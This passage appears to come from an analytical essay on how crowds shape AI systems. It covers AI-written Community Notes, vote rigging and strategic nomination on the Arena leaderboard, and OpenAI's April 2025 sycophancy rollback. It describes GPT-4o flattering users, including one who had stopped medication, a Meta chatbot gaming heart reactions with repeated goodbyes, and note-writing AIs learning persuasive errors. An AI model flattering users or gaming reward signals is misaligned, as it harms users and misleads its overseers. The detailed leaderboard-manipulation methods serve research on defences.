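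Here an AI limits the crowd's influence on a note's text. It adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. It also rarely adopted comments on whether the post needed a note, even though raters' main complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary. When the AI acted on such comments, the next version's score rose about as much as it did after factual challenges. The AI may have adopted only the best of these comments, but the result suggests that it discarded useful information.

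Revision generally improved the collaborative notes, but only 1.8% became Helpful, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The collaborative notes had a median of only five raters, even after De and colleagues combined all versions of each note. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The notes may still be useful, because 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note.

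### When the writer adapts to the raters

A limit on raters' influence controls the chance that a bad note gets through, but the number displayed also depends on how many the writer submits. If 2% of bad notes pass, a volunteer who writes one bad note a day will get about seven displayed in a year, while an AI that writes 500 a day will get about ten displayed every day.

More notes also mean fewer ratings for each one. Laprevotte examined 529,847 waiting notes that met all of the main model's conditions except the minimum score. About a third (33.7%) would eventually pass if they kept getting ratings like those they already had. Many never will, because raters soon stop rating them. Among such notes that were at least six months old, 44.3% had received no ratings from established raters after their first day.

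An AI that adapts to its raters is harder to defend against than one that writes many notes. X's safeguards are designed to detect raters who coordinate, run several accounts or approve only what suits their side. An AI that has learned to write convincing errors doesn't need such raters, because honest people on both sides will approve its notes. Choosing raters at random would not help either, since they can also be persuaded.

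No published evidence shows that this has happened on a large scale, but a false note can do harm even when the raters stop it. Columbia Journalism Review described an AI's false note about a video of a protest in 2025. The note never passed, but screenshots spread and a senator repeated the claim.

An AI writer that adapts can also learn which subjects to avoid. In the largest list of posts available to X's writer, the model that selects posts dropped about a quarter of those on which a human note later succeeded. Avoidance is a particular problem for divisive subjects. DiResta describes false claims that officials had rigged the vote count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election. People and AI systems both submitted notes, and fact-checkers had covered the story, but no note passed. An AI trained to predict approval would learn to skip such posts. Counts of hidden notes would not reveal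 this loss, because the notes would never have been written.

### Limits on the writers

X restricts AI writers as well as raters. According to Miller and colleagues, a new AI writer must first submit 50 notes for automatic checks. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of apparent abuse, and enough must address the post's claims without adding opinion.

After that, a writer's daily quota depends mainly on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated Helpful minus the number rated Not Helpful, divided by its total number of notes. Deleted notes count towards the total, so a writer cannot remove its failures by deleting them. The last column of the table shows the hit rate multiplied by the quota.

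| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus Not Helpful notes per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

An AI writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% can contribute twenty times as much. If three of its last five verdicts are Not Helpful, its quota drops to five notes a day, and if eight of the last ten are, it drops to two. Human writers average a hit rate of about 1.4% on notes with enough ratings to judge, and an AI with that rate could write at most five notes a day.

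These limits address much of the concern about volume, because an AI that submits many poor notes soon loses the ability to submit more, much as a hostile rater runs out of credit under the Influence Limiter. But the quota applies to each account, and one operator can have several. The Community Writer submitted 40,000 notes in 28 days, or about 1,430 a day, which is nearly three times the maximum for one account.

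The quota also discourages work on divisive subjects. X leaves notes with fewer than ten ratings out of one version of the hit rate so that writers aren't penalized for covering obscure posts. But an accurate note still counts as a failure if it splits a hundred raters along party lines, and writers get a larger quota when a false note succeeds by persuading both sides.

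## Arena: how many votes move a chatbot's rank

X limits both the AI systems that write notes and the people who rate them, while the chatbot leaderboard Arena has concentrated on its voters. Arena's defences make it harder for a dishonest crowd to change a ranking, but they do little about the companies that decide which models to enter.

### From anonymous pairs to a score

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena combines the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It scales the scores so that a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. On this scale, a model with a 10-point lead should win only 51.4% of the time.

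The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a UC Berkeley research project, and later became LMArena, then Arena. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026. Arena also sells model developers detailed analyses of how its users judge their models, and its annualised revenue had reached $100 million. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, so developers have a commercial reason to want a higher rank.

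### Votes that move a third model

An attacker can change a model's rank without voting on that model. Suppose there are three models, A, B and C, and each pair has 100 votes. When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks models by their total wins.

| | Honest votes | After three voters switch |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| A against C | 70–30 | 70–30 |
| B against C | 72–28 | 69–31 |
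| Total wins for A | 120 | 120 |
| Total wins for B | 122 | 119 |

With honest votes, B leads A by about 5 points on Arena's scale. If three people who prefer B to C vote for C instead, A takes first place, although no votes involving A change. A's and B's scores depend partly on how each does against C, so worsening B's results against C is enough to put A ahead.

On the real leaderboard, some pairs of models have many more votes than others, but chains of comparisons still connect them all. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that once there are enough votes, any new vote can influence any model's rank.

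The same weakness appears in a much older voting rule, the Borda count. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns one more point for each place higher on a ballot. The earlier election in which one voter helped A by moving C from second place to last used this kind of rule. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier research showing that the Bradley–Terry model implicitly produces a Borda count, because it rewards a high average chance of beating the other candidates. They therefore expected AI leaderboards to share the Borda count's known weaknesses, including strategic voting.

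Another is strategic nomination, which means entering extra candidates to help a favourite. In the example with honest votes, suppose somebody enters a model D that loses to A by 80–20 and to B by 70–30. A now has 200 wins and B has 192, so A leads even though every vote is honest. Each further copy of D adds 10 wins to A's lead.

Fleisig and colleagues also describe strategic prompting, a tactic specific to AI leaderboards. If chatbot A is unusually good in Hungarian, its supporters can ask all their questions in Hungarian and vote for whichever answer is better. Each vote is honest, but together the votes give Hungarian more weight in the ranking than ordinary users' questions would.

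### A thousand votes, or two hundred thousand pairs

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large test. Two of Arena's founders, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, were on the team, which used an offline copy of the site and about 1.7 million real votes. The copy lacked bot protection and other defences, some of which the live site already used.

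The researchers first showed that hiding the models' names offers little protection. Models differ enough in word choice that a simple program could recognise most of them with more than 95% accuracy. The simulated attacker then voted whenever the target model appeared and abstained otherwise.

| Change in rank | Votes cast | Pairs viewed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
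| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The study's main figure of about a thousand votes refers to the middle column. With 129 models, the target appears in only about one pair in 65, so the attacker has to submit far more prompts than votes. Those prompts take time and leave traces that the site can look for. Models that already had many votes were harder to move. It took 3,125 votes to push the third-placed model, which had 77,509, down one place, but only 163 to push the fourth-placed model down to fifth.

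At the time, Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard.

Min and colleagues also used the pairs that the first attacker had skipped. Their simulated attacker tried to identify both models in every pair and voted in whatever way would help the target, even when the target wasn't in the pair. Their data was on the same scale, about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. They report that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's ranking, though most of their experiments used 20,000, about 1.2% of the total. Those 20,000 votes raised the target about 10 places, compared with about 4 when the attacker voted only on pairs that included it.

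The attack still raised the target model by 5 or 6 places when the site never showed that model to the attacker. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes from other users made little difference. But these tests moved a model up from 92nd place, so they are weaker evidence about the top of the table, where models tend to have more votes. In a more realistic test, the attacker had to recognise the models and didn't know how the site chose pairs. The four targets rose between 1 and 9 places, though this test used only 25 models and 23,000 votes.

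### Two surprising votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how much a ranking depends on a few votes when nobody is cheating. They looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In an old dataset of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing just two votes (0.00348%) moved the lead from one version of GPT-4 to another.

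In both votes, the second-placed model lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have a lot of influence in the Bradley–Terry model, because each vote pushes a score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a predicted 95% chance of winning, a win pushes its score up with a force of 0.05 and a loss pushes it down with a force of 0.95, 19 times as strong.

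This doesn't mean an attacker needs only two votes to take over the leaderboard, because the researchers chose the most influential votes after seeing all the data, and an attacker can't delete other people's votes. The two models were also almost tied, so their estimated quality changed little when they swapped places. Rankings of basketball teams were fragile too. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games, or 0.0155%, changed the top team.

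But developers advertise ranks, and a company gains from being able to claim first place even when its lead means almost nothing statistically. Arena also publishes rankings that account for statistical uncertainty. Huang, Shen and colleagues still found leaderboards where one model held first place alone until they removed a small share of the votes.

### Boosts of up to 45 places

In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues tested strategic voting, nomination and prompting on a public Arena dataset of just over 100,000 votes and 55 models, many of them from 2024. They allowed up to 10,000 extra votes or prompts, about 10% of the total, and up to 10 copies of another model.

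| Tactic | Largest rise | How common were large rises? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting, slower method | 20 places | 23 models rose more than 10 places |
| Strategic voting, faster method | 15 places | 21 models rose more than 10 places |
| Strategic nomination | 15 places | Most rises were between 1 and 7 places |
| Strategic prompting | 15 places | Several models reached the top 5 |
| Nomination and prompting together | 45 places | 9 models rose more than 10 places |

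The rise of 45 places is the extreme case. Models were easiest to move when several competitors had scores just above theirs, because a small gain in points took them past many rivals. Ten copies of a helpful competitor lifted one model from 19th to 4th, while others that started nearby moved much less. The results for strategic voting also assume that the attacker can identify the models. In a separate test, the researchers' method identified most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with more than 80% precision. For proprietary models, precision was about 40–50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

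The number of rigged votes needed to raise a model's rank grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Fleisig and colleagues varied the dataset from a quarter of its size to twice its size and found that manipulating the same percentage of votes produced roughly the same rise. In the original dataset, most models that could rise two or three places needed fewer than 2,000 rigged votes. The same share would be 100,000 votes on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million, though this extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested. Arena's leaderboards for coding and search have only about 100,000 votes, so the original figures apply to them more directly.

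Nomination already has some effects that no one intends. Removing one company's whole family of models from the data changed the order of the remaining models, in some cases by as many as 4 places. Having fewer votes caused part of this change, but random removals of the same size didn't account for all of it.

### Making each vote more expensive

Huang, Nasr and colleagues divide the price of an attack into three parts:

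cost = (number of accounts × price per account) + (number of actions × cost per action) + cost of identifying the target.

An action is either a vote or a prompt that the attacker submits without voting. The researchers estimated the last part at $440. On a site with no defences, that is nearly the whole cost, because one account can do everything and each action costs almost nothing. When they published their study in early 2025, Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and malicious-user detection, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

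**Logins and rate limits** together form a limit per person, so their value depends on the price of an account. Suppose Arena allowed 100 actions per account. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 206,000 actions, so the attacker would need 2,060 accounts, which would cost about $536 at the American price for phone verification. A limit of 10 actions would raise the cost to about $5,360, still a small sum for a company whose revenue depends on its reputation.

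Requiring a login keeps out honest people who don't want to identify themselves. It may also change what the others ask, since people may be less willing to ask about their health or finances when the site can identify them. The leaderboard would then reflect a narrower range of uses.

Rate limits mainly affect the most active honest voters. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest a site could set the limit at the median user's level of activity. Half of users would be unaffected, and the rest would lose some votes. This may have some benefit, because without a limit a few enthusiasts can have more influence than thousands of occasional visitors.

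Requiring a CAPTCHA for every vote adds a small cost per vote for an attacker, who can pay a commercial service to solve them. It also interrupts every honest visitor. People who came to compare two answers out of curiosity may leave without voting, while those with a strong interest in the result are more likely to persist.

**New prompts.** The site could ignore or reduce the weight of votes on prompts that people have used before. The attacker would then have to learn how the target answers each new prompt, which Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate would cost about $2.20 per prompt. The bill for 206,000 actions would be about $453,000, far more than the accounts would cost. This wouldn't stop a developer that has secretly marked its own model's answers, because it can recognise them at no extra cost. It would also remove honest information about ordinary questions. If 500 people independently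 ask for help with the same kind of cover letter, that is a good reason to care how well a model answers, but the rule would treat most of their prompts as repeats.

### Discounting suspicious votes

Arena can also look for accounts whose votes differ from everyone else's. Huang, Nasr and colleagues designed a test that compares each user's choices with those expected from an honest voter, and flags the user if an honest voter would produce a pattern that unusual less than 1% of the time. About one honest user in a hundred would therefore be flagged even if all honest people had the same tastes. The risk would be higher for people with unusual needs, such as a lawyer who consistently prefers a model that most visitors find dull and who may look like someone working for its developer.

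The test easily caught attackers who voted at random on pairs that didn't include their target, but missed those who copied the public ranking on those pairs. Min and colleagues similarly found that when about a fifth of the votes in their own attack were normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.

One possible defence is to publish a slightly wrong leaderboard, so that attackers who copy it make recognisable mistakes. In tests by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, adding more noise to the leaderboard made attackers easier to catch, but it also moved models further from their true places, so every honest reader would get a less accurate ranking.

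Min and colleagues tested a rule that filters individual votes instead of accounts, discarding a vote if the existing scores gave the winner too small a chance of winning. The strictest version discarded wins by any model with less than a 30% chance, but the attack still lifted the target by 6 or 7 places instead of 10.

The rule discards a lot of useful information. If A should beat B 75% of the time, honest voters will still choose B in a quarter of the pairs. The rule deletes all those votes, so A appears to win every time. An underrated model also gets no credit for beating much higher-ranked opponents. However, the rule would have removed the two upsets that decided the leader in the study by Huang, Shen and colleagues.

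Sharing Arena's data creates a similar conflict, because outsiders need it to check the rankings but it can also help attackers manipulate them. In LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the company said it would publish all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July 2025. In Min and colleagues' small realistic test, an attacker with the full voting history raised the targets by an average of 5 places, compared with 3 for an attacker who knew only the public scores.

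### Prompts, style and expertise

The defences against fake accounts don't stop strategic prompting, because real people can do it with honest votes. Fleisig and colleagues suggest dividing prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group the same weight. Extra prompts in Hungarian would then make the Hungarian result more precise without giving Hungarian more weight.

Weighting groups equally discards information about what people use chatbots for, and it can give a few voters a lot of power. Suppose a leaderboard has 100,000 votes in 40 languages, with 60,000 in English and 20 in the rarest language. If every language counts equally, each vote in the rarest language has 3,000 times the weight of a vote in English. An attacker could double that language's votes by adding 20. A site could require a minimum number of votes per group, but it would then ignore honest voters in languages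 below the minimum.

Someone also has to choose which groups to balance. When Fleisig and colleagues repeated their attack with prompts grouped by features such as creativity and mathematics instead of language, models still rose by up to 14 places. A site that balanced only languages would still be vulnerable to this attack. They also propose a formula that would automatically reduce the effect of many similar prompts and answers, but so far it is only theoretical.

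Arena corrects for length and style because voters may favour an answer for being longer or better formatted. One way to correct for length is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in length between the two answers. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time between equally good models. The formula would then attribute about 70 rating points to length, so a model that won 60% of the time only by writing more would gain no lead.

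Adjusting for length limits the influence of one reason for voting across all voters. It rests on a judgment that length shouldn't count, which is sometimes wrong, because an answer may be longer when it includes a warning or a worked example that the user needed. If useful detail and padding both make answers longer, the formula can't fully separate them, and it will take some credit away from the more helpful model.

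Correcting for length also doesn't protect a leaderboard from rigged votes. When Min and colleagues attacked a length-corrected leaderboard, the models they targeted still rose by about 4 places on average. One model, Vicuna-7B, rose by up to 13 places, compared with 9 on the uncorrected leaderboard.

Arena could instead accept votes only from experts. The nearest evidence is from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions for which experts compared the answers. Huang, Shen and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 expert votes, or 2.74%, to change which model ranked first, almost 800 times the share needed on Chatbot Arena.

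The expert judges may explain only a little of MT-bench's robustness. When AI judges replaced them, changing the leader still required removing 1.67% of the votes, compared with only 0.018% on Chatbot Arena when AI judges replaced the crowd. The choice of benchmark therefore mattered much more than the choice of judge. MT-bench had only six models and used fixed questions designed to distinguish between them. An expert-only leaderboard might still be more accurate, but it would lose the variety of a crowd that asks its own questions in more than 100 languages.

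### Companies choose what to enter

A developer can raise its rank without casting a vote by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that undisclosed private testing on Chatbot Arena had benefited a handful of companies in this way. One company tested 27 private variants, the most extreme case the paper describes.

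LMArena disputed the criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The company said that any developer could submit as many public and private variants as it liked, as long as LMArena had the capacity, and that larger companies submitted more because they developed more models. It also said that identical copies of a model receive similar scores. In one example, the scores were 1069 and 1054, a difference within the expected statistical error.

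Both sides can be right about the error. Suppose a company enters 27 identical models, each scored with a margin of error of 20 points either way. Each score is a fair estimate on its own, but the highest of the 27 will on average be about 20 points too high. With only two entries, the higher score would be about 6 points too high. Giving every company the same right to submit variants therefore favours those that can afford to make many.

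Luck of this kind fades as a released model collects new votes. But when the variants really differ, the advantage from choosing between them can last, because the company has found the one that Arena's voters like best. That variant may not be the most accurate. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the accuracy-first chatbot was less popular than the others.

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena that differed from the one it released for download. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then published more than 2,000 comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its policy. Requiring a login or CAPTCHA would not have helped, because the votes for the customised model could all have been honest.

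Under a policy updated in April 2026, Arena marks the scores of unreleased models as preliminary and requires the developer to commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks of the score's publication. The developer must also give Arena access for at least 30 days, or Arena will remove the model until it can test it again. These rules make it harder to advertise a score for a model that nobody can use, but they don't require a company to reveal how its other variants did. Arena says in its FAQ that developers test varying numbers of models under codenames, and that a model's score appears under its official name if the model meets both the company's own criteria for release and Arena's policy.

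Developers can also enter copies openly. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026), cited by Fleisig and colleagues, examines how a developer can benefit from submitting clones of its own model. Strategic nomination applies the same idea to copies of other models.

### Giving low-ranked models less weight

Fleisig and colleagues' main defence against strategic nomination is to change the scoring formula rather than restrict voters. In the harmonic version of the Borda count, first place is worth 1 point, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on, so the order of candidates near the bottom matters much less. Researchers studying elections in two Pacific island countries found that strategic voting and nomination worked in Kiribati, which used the ordinary Borda count, but seemed far less effective in Nauru, which used the harmonic version.

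To adapt this to pairwise votes, Fleisig and colleagues first rank the models by how many others each one beats. They then multiply the wins of the model in place r by

weight = (1 − β) + β/r.

The designer chooses β. When β is 0, every win counts fully, as in the usual formula. When β is 0.75, a win by the top model still counts fully, but a win by the tenth-placed model counts about a third as much.

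The next table shows how far nomination could raise a model at different settings. The last column gives the approximate number of pairs, out of 1,485, whose order changes even without manipulation, calculated from the reported correlation between the new and original rankings.

| β | Largest rise from nomination | Average rise | Pairs that change order anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 | 0 |
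| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 10 places | 2.63 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 | 40 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 | 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a setting of 0.75, which cuts the largest rise from 15 places to 8. The average rise increases slightly, so the method limits extreme cases without making manipulation harder in general. A setting of 0.5 also looks attractive because it reduces both the largest and the average rise and changes the honest ranking less. The full harmonic weights are worse than 0.75 on every measure in the table. The researchers have not yet studied how well the method resists other kinds of manipulation.

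The lost signal comes from honest votes for low-ranked models. Suppose a small model is mediocre overall but excellent at translating Amharic. It would win Amharic comparisons fairly, but each win would count for less than a win by a famous model. Users looking for a specialised model would learn less from the ranking.

Arena could also restrict entrants directly by refusing to accept many similar models at once, which Fleisig and colleagues describe as a simple defence. Arena would then have to decide how much similarity to allow. Independent developers often release their own versions of the same open-weight model, so a strict rule could exclude legitimate models that resemble clones. A cap on entries would also restrict the companies that pay for Arena's evaluations.

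## ChatGPT in April 2025: user ratings against expert testers

Arena's votes rank finished models, but ChatGPT users' ratings can also change the model, because OpenAI uses some of them in training. In April 2025 those ratings helped produce a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model flatters or agrees with people whether or not they are right.

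### From training to rollback

The fullest first-hand account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, through reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them.

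The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also used fresher training data and changed the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse.

The automated tests before launch generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, said it felt slightly off.

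Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the new version, known internally as HH, beat several other candidates in A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

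OpenAI followed the user ratings and released the update over 24 and 25 April. Complaints started immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other answers were more worrying, including one described in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), in which ChatGPT praised a user who said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls.

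By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. In its account, OpenAI says launching the model was "the wrong call".

### How a 10% weight can decide the outcome

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how a modest weight on user ratings could have been enough. Suppose a developer scores answers out of 10 on three signals. A signal for correctness and helpfulness has 60% of the weight, a safety check has 30%, and predicted user ratings have 10%. The chatbot drafts two answers to a chemistry question, one of which repeats the user's mistake, and two replies to someone with a weak business plan.

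| Signal | Weight | Chemistry: correct | Chemistry: agrees with mistake | Business plan: frank | Business plan: flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 60% | 9 | 4 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Safety | 30% | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| User ratings | 10% | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Weighted total | | 8.70 | 6.00 | 8.10 | 8.28 |

Users rate the agreeable answer 3 points higher in both cases, which adds 0.3 to its combined score relative to the other answer. This doesn't change the result on the chemistry question, because the correct answer leads by far more on the main signal. On the business plan, the frank reply leads by only 0.2 points on the main signal, worth 0.12 after weighting, so the flattering reply wins. Without the user ratings, and with the other two weights in the same proportion, the frank reply would have won by 0.13.

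Giving user ratings a low weight doesn't cap their influence over what the model learns. With a 10% weight, users can move an answer's score by at most 1 point out of 10, but the scores determine which answers training encourages, and a fraction of a point can change the result. In this example, the users' preferred reply wins whenever the frank reply leads by less than 0.5 points on the main signal. Cutting the users' weight to 1% would lower that threshold to about 0.05 points, so they would still decide the closest cases.

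The effect also builds up over many prompts, because the users' preference for flattery pushes in the same direction each time. When the main signal scores two replies almost equally, its small errors sometimes favour the frank reply and sometimes the flattering one, so they tend to cancel out. Meanwhile, the chatbot keeps getting chemistry right, which may be why a model can become much more flattering while still scoring well on maths and coding tests.

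### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has published the reward weights it used in a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users leave on about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

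| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, and when hearts had the highest weight, it sometimes did so in reply after reply while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

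Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 replies. The users who left the original hearts had been honest, but nobody had asked for a chatbot that kept saying goodbye. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores, because users seldom leave hearts on refusals.

Meta's method differs from the sum in the business-plan example because each signal had its own set of prompts, so part of the loss in helpfulness may reflect training effort that went to hearts instead. Han and colleagues considered the version with a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance. To address the repeated goodbyes, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer's helpfulness score is already high.

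### Giving testers the power to stop a launch

Before April 2025, OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. In its account of the episode, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

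This limits the whole crowd's influence, since good user results should no longer be enough to overrule a serious objection from the testers. It is weaker than a veto because OpenAI's managers still weigh the evidence and make the decision. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

OpenAI kept using feedback. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term reactions and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, the company said it had "changed how we use feedback" but did not explain how. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a click, and people may remain satisfied for years with a chatbot that flatters them.

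The company was more specific about GPT-5, released the same month. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), developers scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. GPT-5's main non-reasoning model scored 0.052 on a test of sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

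In the business-plan example, suppose a sycophancy signal had the same weight as the user ratings and gave the frank reply 9 and the flattering one 3. It would reverse the result, because its 6-point gap is twice the users' 3-point gap. Such a signal offsets the users' ratings without limiting their influence, so it works only while it detects the flattery. GPT-5 also still used users' preferences, because the software that chose which model should answer a question learned partly from how often users preferred each response and when they switched models.

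### The same public, two kinds of feedback

The crowd arguably misled OpenAI, though there was no brigading and nobody needed to misreport an opinion. Users in the A/B test sincerely liked a model that was bad for some of them, and their approval outweighed a correct warning from a few experts. Asking more people would not have helped, because the crowd did not meet the jury theorem's competence condition.

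The public also found the fault faster than OpenAI's own process did, and one weekend of complaints achieved what the testers had not. People who press a thumb button judge a single answer, usually one addressed to them, whereas people who complained online could compare many answers and explain what was wrong. They could also see strangers receiving the same absurd praise, which makes a compliment look less sincere.

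Complaints aren't always a better guide, though. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August, many users wanted the old model back. In *Lecture 13*, on how developers shape a model's personality, Lambert says the backlash was so intense that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within about 24 hours. These complaints favoured the more sycophantic model, but they also contained information about what people valued in it.

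OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer in response to feedback that it was too formal. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company as saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Users could ask for a change, while OpenAI tested separately for the sycophancy that had caused trouble in April.

Users also influence a company through its sales and reputation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote in another memo that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as Arena's. Limiting user ratings in training would not remove these pressures.

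### What a hard limit would have caught

The expert testers could probably have stopped HH if they had had a veto and been willing to use it based only on an impression. Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The main failure was the testers' lack of authority if their warning was specific, but if it was vague, OpenAI also lacked a way to turn their unease into evidence.

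The downside of a veto depends on how often testers object to updates that would have turned out well, which OpenAI did not report. Suppose they had misgivings about 10 of 30 updates, including all 3 that were harmful. An automatic veto would prevent the 3 harmful launches but also block 7 good ones, some of which might contain improvements in science or coding unrelated to the testers' concern. Delaying a launch until somebody has investigated the testers' misgivings would sacrifice fewer of these improvements.

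Hands-on testing has since been useful in a case with much lower stakes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models began to mention goblins too often, partly because a reward signal favoured such creatures. Employees noticed the habit immediately when they tried GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool.

Han and colleagues' proposed condition might have stopped the repeated goodbyes but not necessarily the flattery, because a minimum standard helps only if the signal it uses can detect the fault. If the developer in the business-plan example counted user ratings only for answers that scored at least 7.5 on the main signal, both replies would qualify and the flattering one would still win.

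OpenAI could have excluded thumbs data from training. This would have removed one cause of the April problem but also discarded many useful reports, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users may be the first to notice that an answer did not address what they asked or was too long to use. Staff could still have read the ratings as fault reports, but far more slowly than a reward model can learn from them.

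It would be hard to discard only the votes for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,759 comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which the user had made a claim. Voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was 14.2 points when the user had made a correct factual claim, so a rule that discounted votes for agreement would often penalise a chatbot for correctly agreeing with users. But the gap was 23.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships, where agreement does more harm. To distinguish harmful agreement from correct agreement, a developer has to judge the user's claim as well as the vote.

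Choosing a different crowd might lose less information than limiting the existing crowd's influence. For the Community Alignment dataset, researchers recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. The gap for the same invalid claims there was −2.3 points, a slight preference for the less agreeable answer. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the choice of raters may explain only part of the difference.

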